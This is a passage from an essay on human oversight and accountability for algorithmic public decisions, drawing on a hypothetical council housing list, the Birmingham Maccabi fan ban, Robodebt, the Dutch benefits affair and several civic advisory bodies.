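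An override rate therefore proves little by itself. The hypothetical housing officer who corrects two or three rankings out of 400 has a rate of about 0.6%, close to the Polish figure, even though she worked all day. An officer who made no mistakes would still change only 5% of the rankings, and one who changed 30% would introduce far more errors than she fixed. To learn anything useful, the council would have to ask someone else to assess, from the documents, a sample of the rankings she changed and a sample of those she accepted.

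### Where people improved decisions

Some overseers do well. Green acknowledges an evaluation of Allegheny County's child-welfare screening tool that found staff were able to override many of its errors. He also cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. The housing officer could likewise estimate a household's medical need from the letter before looking at the score. This takes time, and people tend to like a system less when they have to work this way, but it is feasible for a sample of 100.

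Another method has the machine give a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. Sterz and colleagues report that on certain tasks this makes people and machine together more accurate. The method could help establish whether a letter describes a lung condition, but not how many points a lung condition should earn, because that is a policy question with no correct answer for the set to contain.

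These results suggest that it matters whether the overseer can see the error in the material before her. The housing officer can notice that the letter and the score disagree, while a judge cannot see whether a defendant will return to court. Green argues that overseers face a nearly impossible task, because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than people and then ask people to check the predictions. That problem is serious for the judge but less so for an officer whose job is to notice a misread letter, since she can read it better than the machine did. However, the studies were not designed to test this explanation, and they differ in many other ways.

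### Overseeing language models

Most of this evidence concerns scores and simple recommendations. The Polish system added up points, the Joint Research Centre used a standard statistical model, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review excluded tools that summarise documents. These findings may not carry over to a council that uses a language model to summarise hospital letters.

Summaries are probably harder to oversee than scores. A zero for medical need can look odd beside a thick file, but a fluent summary that leaves out the lung condition looks complete. The social worker Lyu and colleagues heard about caught Copilot's mistaken summary of her assessment, but she already knew the case. An officer who has never met the family would have to read the original letter to catch such a mistake, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

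People interviewed by Lyu and colleagues reported that some council staff use ChatGPT "secretly" and put sensitive case notes into it. An overseer can't check the output of a tool she doesn't know her colleagues are using.

Oversight is also difficult when a system takes many steps on its own. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several AI systems interact, and that such systems may need built-in limits before deployment. They also warn that relying on AI can erode the skills needed to oversee it. An officer who has not assessed an application by hand for two years may be slower to notice that a ranking is wrong.

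*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares ways for a person to oversee an AI system. Approving every decision gives the most control but turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Watching for exceptions is faster but depends on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing overall results can cover any number of cases but reveals harm to an individual late. The book recommends combining these methods according to what is at stake. A council could have an officer read every application that mentions a sick child and a sample of the others, and have an analyst review the whole list each month.

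### The role or the conditions

Supporters of a named person can accept nearly all of these findings and still defend the role. They argue that the poor results come from giving someone the job without the time or authority to do it, and don't show that the role itself is useless. Polish clerks lacked time and feared their supervisors, so their 1% is weak evidence of what a clerk with an hour and a sympathetic manager would have done.

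They can also point to specific things that most overseers lack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls for training that includes cases known to be wrong, and for managers not to penalise overseers whose overrides slow the work down. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on workshops about the design of such jobs, adds that the task should be stimulating and leave the overseer some autonomy, unlike confirming 400 rankings every Friday. The AI Act similarly requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support.

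This reply works well for Poland but less well elsewhere. Judges have more authority than almost any other official, yet they still seem to override risk scores in harmful ways at times. The professionals in the European experiment were free to reject the advice, saw how each characteristic had affected a grade, and had money at stake. Time and authority are probably necessary for good oversight, but these cases suggest they are not enough.

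Overseers may also need feedback. The European professionals complained that they did not learn whether their decisions, or the system's, had turned out well. The housing officer does not learn this either, because she no longer sees a family once it drops to the bottom of the list. If the council told her each month which of the rankings she accepted had later proved wrong, she could learn what to look for.

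Requiring the officer to answer for her checks could also help, but it can backfire. Sterz and colleagues suggest that someone may pay closer attention if she expects to explain herself, but may leave a doubtful ranking alone if she must file a report after every override. The county in Pennsylvania requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and Green wants researchers to evaluate this practice. A council could reduce the deterrent by asking the officer to justify a random selection of the rankings she accepts as well, so that agreeing with the machine is no longer the easier choice.

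Better working conditions would not answer all of Green's criticism. He argues that even a perfect overseer can do harm by making it easier to defend a system that should not be in use. He would require an agency to justify the system in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and to get public approval before using it. His argument is a good reason for somebody other than the officer to decide whether a machine should rank families, but it is not a reason for the council to do without her. Green also rejects letting algorithms run unsupervised.

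### An experiment on the housing list

The dispute about conditions can be tested, but researchers have rarely run the right kind of trial in real institutions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes one criminal justice study as among very few experimental evaluations in that field. Green wants agencies to run experiments before adopting a system, starting with laypeople in a laboratory.

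For the housing list, several councils could pool old applications for which experienced officers had agreed on the right ranking. The researchers would plant known errors among them, including misread letters, and assign housing officers at random to three groups. The first would check a list of 400 applications in one day, with 67 seconds for each and a manager waiting for the result. The second would have several minutes for each application, the right to hold the list back without penalty, and monthly feedback. The third would rank applications by hand. The researchers would also compare the results with the system's own rankings. Because the applications are old, no family would lose a home through a planted error.

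The researchers would have to count both the errors that officers caught and the correct rankings that they wrongly changed. If better conditions raised the share of errors noticed from half to three-quarters, about 60 planted errors in each group would give a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards, assuming each error was an independent test. But errors checked by the same officer are not independent, so each group would need a fair number of officers. The trial should also last for months, because an officer is likely to be more alert in her first week than after twenty uneventful weeks.

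The trial's result would apply only to the version of the system tested. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* includes simulations in which a tool's measured effect on decisions changes when its designers change the score at which it flags a case. A council would therefore need to repeat the trial, at least on a small scale, after a major update.

If the well-supported officers caught most of the planted errors and wrongly changed few correct rankings, the supporters of a named person would be right that councils have been under-resourcing a workable role. If they did hardly better than the rushed group, the council should probably move their hours to appeals and to finding faults that the supplier has to repair. The officers might also catch misread letters but do no better than chance on judgements about future need. The council could then keep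 the Friday check for documents and stop presenting it as a safeguard for everything else.

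## Who was held to account when public systems failed

Suppose the Friday check has failed and the local newspaper has printed the family's story. The council wants to name a culprit, and the housing officer is the easiest to find because her initials on the list show that she confirmed it. Dismissing her would also cost far less than cancelling the contract. The file doesn't mention the chief executive, who decided how many hours she had for 400 applications.

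### Blame at the bottom and blame at the top

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator nearest a highly automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure the operator could barely control.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The control-room light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators had reason to think it was shut. They misread the emergency and reduced the flow of water that would have helped cool the reactor. Many accounts then attributed the accident to operator error, although the operators had not designed the panel.

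In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the employee in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised how Uber managed safety and supervised its operators, and she had no say in either. A person can therefore be at fault and still be a moral crumple zone, if their share of the blame is much larger than their share of the control.

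In the opposite failure, the head of the organisation resigns and everyone treats the matter as closed, but the successor inherits the same software, contract and staff shortage. In the housing case, the chief executive could resign within days while the system went on scoring unreadable pages as zero. A resignation looks more like accountability because a powerful person has suffered a consequence, but it can end the questioning before anyone has given the explanation that Bovens's definition also requires.

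### A football match in Birmingham

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli team, with no away fans in the stadium. The police had argued for keeping them out, largely because of disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. One of the police documents also mentioned a Maccabi match that never took place, an error produced by Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

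West Midlands Police wrote the case for the ban. The force's silver commander, who planned the operation, prepared the main report, and the gold commander, who set its strategy, wrote a supporting letter. Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood told MPs that Chief Constable Craig Guildford had the final decision on the force's recommendation, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of parliamentary debates.

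The advice came from a Safety Advisory Group that Birmingham City Council had convened. Such groups are made up of representatives of local authorities, event organisers and other bodies, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The Birmingham group consisted of agencies rather than residents, although some elected councillors sat on it, so its conduct is poor evidence of how a panel of tenants would behave.

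The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) makes clear that the decision belonged to the council, which issues the ground's safety certificate. In practice, the group's chair wrote to Aston Villa, advising it to cut Maccabi's ticket allocation to zero. Simon Foster, the elected police and crime commissioner, told the committee that accountability and liability rested with the group and that the police had not made the decision. Mahmood told the Commons that the council had made the decision on the group's advice.

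Sir Andy Cooke, the official who examined the evidence most closely, was then the chief inspector of constabulary, who reports on how well police forces work. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) concluded that the police had pressed their case for a ban so strongly that the group's members had little or no option but to accept it. On his account, the police had come close to deciding the ban, although formally they only recommended it.

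### From a video call to a ban

The police had originally planned for away fans to attend. By early September they knew the match was risky, because they had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to arm themselves. They changed their position after a video call with Dutch police commanders on 1 October and after reading official Dutch reports. Nobody recorded the call. The officer who attended turned his handwritten notes into an email and then disposed of the notes.

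At the group's first meeting, on 7 October, the silver commander gave a spoken briefing that Cooke found materially accurate. The next day the gold commander asked the group to review whether away fans should attend. The chair asked for a clearer rationale, and on 10 October the gold commander replied with a letter containing several inaccurate statements. The Home Affairs Committee later learned that some of the letter's questionable material had come from an AI search. The group met again on 16 October and decided on the ban.

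Ministers objected publicly, and the prime minister called the ban the wrong decision. The group then arranged another meeting for 24 October, which its chair described as a wholly fresh consideration. For this meeting, the silver commander wrote a much longer report that included the invented match, and the ban stayed in place.

The fictitious match cannot have caused the original decision, which came eight days earlier. Other AI-sourced claims may have contributed, because the letter of 10 October had already reached the chair. But the police had asked for the review before they sent that letter, and they had worries about local violence that did not depend on Copilot, so they would probably have recommended a ban without it.

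### Eight inaccuracies, one of them Copilot's

Cooke's letter to the home secretary lists eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October. Most of them concern Amsterdam.

| Statement in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's latest match in Britain was against West Ham in November 2023 | No such match took place; a member of the force attributed it to Copilot |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200, and said that 5,000 referred to a match in Paris |
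| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli armed forces | The police had merged several sources and presented the result as fact |
| Some 500 to 600 fans apparently set out to target Muslim communities | Fans did target Muslims and pro-Palestinians, but as individuals, not in residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down; official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
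| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports contained one report of an assault on one driver, and damage to other vehicles |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Somebody threw a Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke attributed only the first of the eight entries to an AI error. The committee, which later saw confidential evidence, wrote that a Copilot query had also produced some of the key claims about Amsterdam, but it did not identify each one. So Copilot may have contributed to more than one of the eight, but people had plainly exaggerated or misunderstood some of what the Dutch told them.

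Cooke attributed the errors mainly to confirmation bias, favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. The police spoke to their Dutch counterparts but apparently not to forces in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. Some of the material in the final report had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the commander in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The invented football match was easy to check, but the force did not put the report through its existing process, which might have caught the error.

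The police also heard from an unbalanced set of people. They consulted the Community Security Trust, a charity that protects British Jews, whose representative warned them that he did not speak for the local community. He also said that a ban would feel like an attack on Jews, whether or not they supported Maccabi. The force did not consult Birmingham's Jewish representatives before recommending the ban. The Home Affairs Committee thought that meeting them might have brought out a different view of the fans. This gives some support to those who want affected people included in decisions, though nobody can know whether the police would have listened.

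### Three answers about AI

On 1 December 2025 the committee asked Guildford where the West Ham match had come from. He said it came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told the MPs that his force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. He gave Cooke's inspectors a similar assurance about the report, but another interviewee told them that the match was an AI hallucination, a false statement that an AI system presents as fact.

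On 12 January Guildford wrote to the committee to correct himself. He apologised and said he had honestly believed what he told the MPs, based on advice from others.

The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not deliberately misled it. It had evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had told him about it at first. But others in the force knew about it by 6 January, and he had known since 1 December that MPs were asking. The committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

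Guildford could hardly have stopped a staff member from typing one question into Copilot, but he had five weeks between the hearings to order someone to trace one sentence to its source, and the authority to get an answer. By Thompson's standard, an executive answers for mistakes he should have expected, so the case against Guildford is much stronger for the failure to trace the sentence than for the search itself. He was also responsible for whether staff knew which tools they could use. The force had an ethics committee to advise on its data projects, but the committee was unlikely to review a search that no one had authorised.

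### A chief constable the home secretary could not dismiss

Mahmood received Cooke's letter on 14 January 2026 and told the Commons the same day that Guildford no longer had her confidence. She could not dismiss him, because Parliament had removed the home secretary's power to dismiss chief constables in 2011 and left it with elected police and crime commissioners. Her Conservative opponent, Chris Philp, argued that an older law still allowed her to direct the commissioner to dismiss Guildford. She replied that a court would not read the law that way, and announced that the government would restore the home secretary's power.

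As commissioner, Foster could have dismissed Guildford but did not. At the hearing on 1 December, he said he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, though he was still making inquiries. He also read out long passages from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted that intelligence. The committee concluded that he had appeared to put defending the chief constable above holding him to account, until new information made that position untenable. Cooke found that the force had not briefed Foster proactively, which partly excuses him.

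Guildford announced his retirement on Friday 16 January and left at once, complaining of a political and media frenzy. Foster said Guildford had acted with honour. The following Monday, Foster referred him to the police watchdog, according to The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*. Wood's (2026) *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* reports that Guildford left with almost £60,000.

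A single executive ran the force, and a single elected person could question and dismiss him. But the facts were brought out by a newspaper, a committee of MPs and an inspectorate that gathered about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews. None of the three could dismiss the executive. Public pressure achieved much of what the formal power of dismissal was supposed to achieve, and a less famous case would attract less pressure.

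### What the committee found about the advisory group

The Home Affairs Committee was almost as critical of the Safety Advisory Group as of the police. The group's members had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that they had to ask for more justification afterwards. The disorder in Amsterdam was on public record, so they could have checked the police account against official Dutch documents. Instead, they asked the police for more detail, which gave the police a chance to strengthen their case, and the case came to include false claims.

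In the group's defence, its job was only to advise on safety, and its members had reason to trust the police about policing. The committee accepted that the group could not weigh the effects on community relations or national politics, and that such groups are not equipped to challenge the evidence they receive. It asked the government to consider giving such groups guidance on how much they should challenge evidence, and a way to escalate exceptional cases.

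Some councillors on the group had campaigned against the match. One had appeared in a video promoting a petition to cancel it but did not declare this at the first meeting. She withdrew from the meeting of 24 October. The committee could not determine whether political pressure had caused the ban. It recommended that elected politicians should not sit on such groups.

That remedy would make the group's advice more independent, but it would also remove the only members local voters could replace. In the invented council, the equivalent would be a panel of only housing staff and the supplier's engineers, which might avoid electioneering but never ask what happens to a photographed letter.

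### The misconduct investigation

The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), opened its investigation in January and gave its latest update on 26 August 2026. After examining more than 600 pieces of evidence, it notified five people that it was investigating their conduct. It sees an indication that Guildford, along with a senior serving officer and a staff member, may have committed gross misconduct, which is serious enough for dismissal. It is investigating two other senior officers for possible misconduct. None of the five has yet faced a disciplinary hearing, and the IOPC stresses that its notices do not mean one will follow.

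The allegations differ according to what each person controlled. Investigators are asking whether Guildford failed to have the report scrutinised enough, and whether the senior officer who led the work on it failed to ensure it was accurate. They allege that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. If investigators prove this, the staff member made a mistake within their control. But the staff member did not decide that the report would bypass the intelligence unit, and could not make commanders check it. A disciplinary panel that gave the staff member the heaviest penalty would come close to what Elish described.

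Retirement does not protect Guildford from a misconduct finding. In an unrelated case, another former chief constable, Scott Chilton, retired in April 2025 while under investigation. A disciplinary panel still found gross misconduct and barred him from police work, according to the IOPC's *Former chief constable Scott Chilton barred from policing*. A ban has less effect on someone who has already ended his career.

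Some wider change has followed Guildford's departure. The acting chief constable has apologised to Jewish residents, and the force has promised to investigate every reported antisemitic hate crime. In September the inspectorate published its final report on policing and event safety. It contains 37 recommendations and calls for a review led by ministers, according to Professional Security's *Inspectors flag up public safety concerns at events*. Much less of the public response deals with AI. None of the Home Affairs Committee's five recommendations mentions it, although the call for more attention to detail would cover checking a chatbot's output. A new chief constable with the same research habits could make the same mistake about a different subject.

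### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed far more people than the Birmingham ban, though its technology was far simpler and involved no machine learning. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used an automated process to compare the income that welfare recipients had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not supply better evidence, the system averaged the annual income over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

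The averaging was wrong for anyone whose income varied. A woman might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income during that time. Her tax record would show A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The system would then treat her as having hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and would demand back part of her benefits.

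Before Robodebt, staff had usually made further enquiries, for example by contacting an employer. The scheme removed much of that work and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. It stopped relying on income averaging alone in November 2019, the same month it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid.

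Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led a Royal Commission into the scheme and reported in July 2023. She called the scheme crude and cruel, and found it neither fair nor legal. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 contained no sign of this problem. Holmes also heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

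Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the scheme began and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position appeared to have changed. Morrison rejected this finding. She also found that Alan Tudge, a later minister, had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. In Holmes's view, Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, had known that the cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Junior staff had raised objections. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to Campbell in 2017 to explain what was going wrong, but she had no power to stop it.

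Sanctions for officials came later and were light compared with the findings. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It named two former department heads, Campbell with 12 breaches and Renée Leon with 13. Leon, who ran the department when it abandoned averaging, disputed the result and said she had sought definitive legal advice as quickly as she could. Penalties for officials still in the service included fines and demotions. The commission could not penalise those who had left, including Campbell, who had resigned from a senior defence post in 2023, soon after Holmes reported.

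Holmes had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate them. After hundreds of people complained, the commission's inspector found that its head, Paul Brereton, had stayed too closely involved in the decision after declaring a conflict of interest. A former High Court judge reconsidered the referrals, and in February 2025 the commission opened an investigation into all six. The commission can find that someone engaged in corrupt conduct, but only a court can convict them.

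The government paid for the damage with public money. It refunded what it had collected, dropped the remaining debts, and agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. No minister or official had to contribute. This protects people in public office from financial ruin over honest mistakes, but it also means that even a large bill gives them little personal reason to be careful.

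Elish's concept unexpectedly fits the recipients, whom the government accused of owing money. For years the blame fell on them, although they had no control over the calculation, and it eventually reached ministers and department heads. Similarly, before anyone finds the misread letter, the invented council might tell the family they had failed to prove their child was ill.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

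In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many to repay entire childcare benefits over small errors. From 2013 it selected applications for checks with a self-learning risk model that used the applicant's nationality as an input. The model was only part of the cause, because the strict repayment rules came from the law and from how officials and courts read it. A parliamentary inquiry published a severe report in December 2020, and the cabinet of Mark Rutte resigned in January 2021. Rutte won the election two months later and remained prime minister until 2024. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, but this was a payment from one part of the state to another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case because the tax authority, as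 part of the state, was immune from prosecution for this work under Dutch law, and they saw no evidence that individual officials had committed crimes. The state has since paid compensation, usually at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim, although many waited years for a full settlement.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who had control | Who explained | Who paid | Who lost office |
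|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | Police commanders in practice; the council in law | The chief constable, inaccurately at first, and other officials before MPs | The fans lost their trip; public money funded the chief constable's leaving payment | The chief constable, by retiring |
| Robodebt | Ministers and department heads | Ministers and officials, at a Royal Commission | The Australian government | Campbell resigned after the report; no minister lost a post over the scheme while in government |
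| Dutch benefits affair | The tax authority, ministers and the lawmakers who set strict rules | Ministers and officials, at a parliamentary inquiry | The Dutch state | The whole cabinet, though its prime minister returned |

In all three cases, people with real power were blamed. That counts against the most pessimistic reading of Elish, that the person nearest the machine is always blamed. It also supports making an executive answerable, since forums could identify senior people who had controlled the budget, the staff or the rules, and could ask how they had used that control.

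Each organisation already had an executive in charge, but that was not enough. The people who would usually hold the executive to account did so poorly. Foster defended his chief constable, and Australian ministers went on defending Robodebt after tribunal members had begun to reject its debts. Most of the explanation of what went wrong came from outsiders who could obtain documents and question people one by one, and in Australia this happened only after a change of government. A committee of councillors therefore needs access to the supplier's records and somebody to investigate for it. Otherwise, the chief executive's answer may be no better than Guildford's first two answers.

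Losing office was also a weak measure of accountability. Guildford left before any disciplinary finding, and Rutte's cabinet fell weeks before an election that was already due. Neither departure helped the people affected understand how the error had happened, or repaired the harm. Inquiries explained the errors, and public money paid for any repair.

Three cases are too few to establish how often the right person is blamed. Only Birmingham involved generative AI, and its disciplinary process is unfinished. Robodebt calculated debts using arithmetic, and harsh rules contributed at least as much as a model to the Dutch affair. None of the cases tested a trained overseer with the power to stop the system, or a residents' panel that had examined it beforehand.

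These cases are also a biased sample, because they became known through national inquiries, which exist to find fault with powerful people. If a council dismisses a housing officer over one misread letter, no national inquiry will investigate who set her hours. Moral crumple zones may be common in such small cases, but almost nobody would have a reason to count them.

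## Whether advice without a vote changes the decision

A tenants' panel could warn the council about scanned letters, and the councillors could still buy the system unchanged. Arnstein's ladder ranks that panel the same as one whose warning the councillors act on. Telling the two apart requires comparing what a panel advised with what the decider did next. Oakland, Amsterdam, the English West Midlands and New York each have enough of a record to attempt this comparison.

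### Signs of influence

Advice has influenced a decision if the decision would have been different without it. Nobody can observe what the council would have done without the panel's advice, so observers rely on signs. The clearest sign is that the council withdraws the system. The council may instead keep the system but add a condition, such as sending every unreadable page to an officer. It may reject the advice and publish its reasons, which leaves the decision unchanged but gives the family something to quote to the councillors later. It may also neither act on the advice nor give reasons.

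These signs can mislead. A council that has run out of money may cancel the purchase and give the tenants credit for the decision. The strongest influence may leave no trace, because staff who expect an awkward question change or drop a proposal before the panel sees it. Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, found that data scientists at West Midlands Police anticipated their ethics committee's concerns in this way. So a panel that approves nearly everything may have little influence, or departments may have learned to send it better proposals.

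### Oakland's cameras

*Cities turn to privacy boards to rebuild trust* (Wray, 2022) reports that by 2022 Oakland's privacy commission had approved almost every technology it reviewed, with conditions, and that the city council had overruled it only once, on a minor point about sharing data with third parties. These claims came from the city's chief privacy officer and the commission's chair, who both had reason to think well of the commission.

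Some of the conditions were specific. The public works department wanted cameras with number-plate readers to catch people who dump rubbish illegally. The commission recommended approval on condition that the department delete the data after a set number of days and let only its dumping enforcement officers, not the police, look at it. After someone asked what would happen if a camera recorded a murder, the city drew up a list of violent crimes for which the department must hand over its data. Wray also describes limits on police drones, which may not monitor protests or use facial recognition, but does not say which limits the commission asked for and which the police had already offered.

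Oakland began using Flock Safety's license plate readers in 2024, and the police later proposed a new use policy that would let them add feeds from private cameras. In October 2025 the city's privacy commission voted 4–2 to recommend that the council not adopt the policy, according to Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*. Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025) reports that the commission was concerned about the vendor and about who might receive the data. Opponents feared that federal immigration officers would obtain the data despite the city's policies against helping them.

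Two members, Brian Hofer and Sean Everhart, resigned soon afterwards. Local News Matters reports that they blamed a growing emphasis on mass surveillance in both the council and the commission, and one of them then sued the police department.

On 18 November the council's public safety committee split 2–2, which stalled the contract. More than 100 people had signed up to speak, and the vast majority opposed it, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). A month later the full council approved the contract by seven votes to one. Hoodline's *Oakland City Council Approves $2M Contract with Flock Safety Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025) puts its value at $2 million over two years and says it could include connecting private cameras. Carroll Fife cast the only vote against, so Rowena Brown, who had opposed the proposal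 in committee, had evidently changed her mind.

The commission therefore lost on the main question. The tied committee vote matched its advice, but many angry residents also attended, so nobody can say whether the commission or the crowd caused the tie. Local News Matters had expected the proposal to return with amendments, and any safeguard that answered the commission's objections would count as an added condition.

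The commission has continued with fewer people. Five members, the smallest possible majority of nine seats, voted at its June 2026 meeting. They reviewed the police's annual report on the plate readers, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *July 2 Privacy Advisory Commissions Agenda* (2026). In July a council committee took up a police request that, according to a resident's comment on City of Oakland's *OPD Surveillance Technology*, would expand the reasons officers may search the data. The resident also claimed that 290 cameras scanned more than 638 million plates in 2025.

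### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on matters such as work and income. At the end of 2021, city staff consulted it about Smart Check, an algorithm that would label each application for social assistance as worth investigating or not. An employee would then check the label. The staff explained the data, the parameters and their own analysis of bias, and took questions, according to the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam.

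In March 2022 the Participation Council told the city to stop. It argued that treating a person's age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregular applications was disproportionate. More broadly, it objected to using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The development team treated this answer as a list of faults to repair. It removed variables that might discriminate, took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, and in April 2023 began a pilot on real applications with a model that used 15 data points. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the Participation Council's contribution as "valuable input", which understates the Council's advice to stop.

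The evaluation at the end of 2023 found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer applications. The test for bias was inconclusive. The city's account gives no figures for these results, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog summary, states that the model at first unfairly targeted migrants and men and later, despite attempts to correct it, Dutch nationals and women. If that is right, removing a few variables would not have been enough to prevent bias.

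By then the city had a second critic, the digital-rights advocate Hans de Zwart. He had been advising it informally for almost two years when he learned in February 2023 that it planned to run every welfare application through an algorithm. He says in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) that he nearly fell off his chair. In early November he recommended ending Smart Check because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. The responsible alderman, Groot Wassink, stopped further development the same month, saying that the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024.

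The Participation Council's advice changed the model but did not prevent the pilot. The project ended 20 months after that advice, on similar grounds. By then the alderman also had an inconclusive bias test and an expert's recommendation, either of which might have been enough to end it. According to the Pulitzer Center, Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had seen its promising early results as a vindication.

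De Koning's view deserves some weight, because advice can change a decision without improving it. If the pilot reduced the number of applicants flagged without good reason, returning to the old method probably meant that some people faced investigations they would have avoided under Smart Check. The city discontinued the Participation Council in 2024.

### West Midlands Police and its ethics committee

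The data ethics committee for West Midlands Police, set up in 2019, has the best-studied record. The force's data lab brings projects to it at any stage, from idea to finished tool. The committee has no budget or powers of its own. It can advise approval, amendments or rejection, or ask for more information, but the chief constable decides.

Oswald and colleagues interviewed 26 people, including ten committee members and six people from the lab and the police. Marion Oswald chairs the committee and another of the researchers sits on it, so colleagues with no such link analysed the insiders' interviews. That reduces the risk of bias, but the study was still unlikely to conclude that the committee was useless.

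The committee's influence was clearest on Most Serious Violence, a project to predict whether a person would commit a gun or knife offence within two years. An interviewee from the lab or police recalled offering the committee a 54% prediction and being told repeatedly that it was not good enough. The developers later found a coding error, and the true figure was much lower. They shelved the project, partly because of the committee.

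The committee also changed a tool that estimates whether an offender will move on to more harmful crime. The lab removed records of stop-and-searches in which officers had found nothing, and a police interviewee said the tool lost no accuracy as a result. On the committee's advice, the lab also at first left out data about people whom the police had only suspected, but this success may not last. An internal evaluation in 2022 recommended including suspect data, and the two sides were still arguing about it in June 2024.

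The committee seems to have missed a warning in the same evaluation. Between September 2021 and April 2022 the tool was right 92% of the time overall, but only 38% of its flags for future high-harm offenders were correct. Those figures and the tool's other measured rates fit a group in which about 54 of every 1,000 offenders go on to commit high-harm crimes. The tool would flag about 107 of the 1,000, about 66 of them wrongly. Its performance had declined since earlier tests, but Oswald and colleagues found no comment on the decline in the committee's minutes. The minutes are not a full transcript, so a member may have raised it.

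Follow-up is the weakest part of the arrangement. No public document systematically records whether the force took each piece of advice. Projects come back to the committee mostly when members ask, and one member admitted there was a "tiny chance" that some were going ahead without anyone telling the committee. The lab complained that members discussed their advice in private and often gave no reasons for it, so the data scientists had to infer the concern from the minutes and occasionally fixed the wrong problem.

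More recent documents suggest some improvement. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Panel Recommendations* (2025) sets out members' worries alongside grades such as "Proceed with minor amendments". The committee, now called the Ethics Panel, describes in its 2024/25 report several reviews of a chatbot that answers calls to 101, the police's non-emergency number. After members objected, the force began telling callers that they were not speaking to a person, and later redesigns let callers bypass the chatbot and speak to a person. This is the panel's own account of its success, but anyone can check the changes by ringing 101.

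The *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* does not include Microsoft's Copilot, the source of the invented football match, among the projects it names. The report describes only the main reviews, so Copilot may have come up at a meeting.

### New York's task force and its successors

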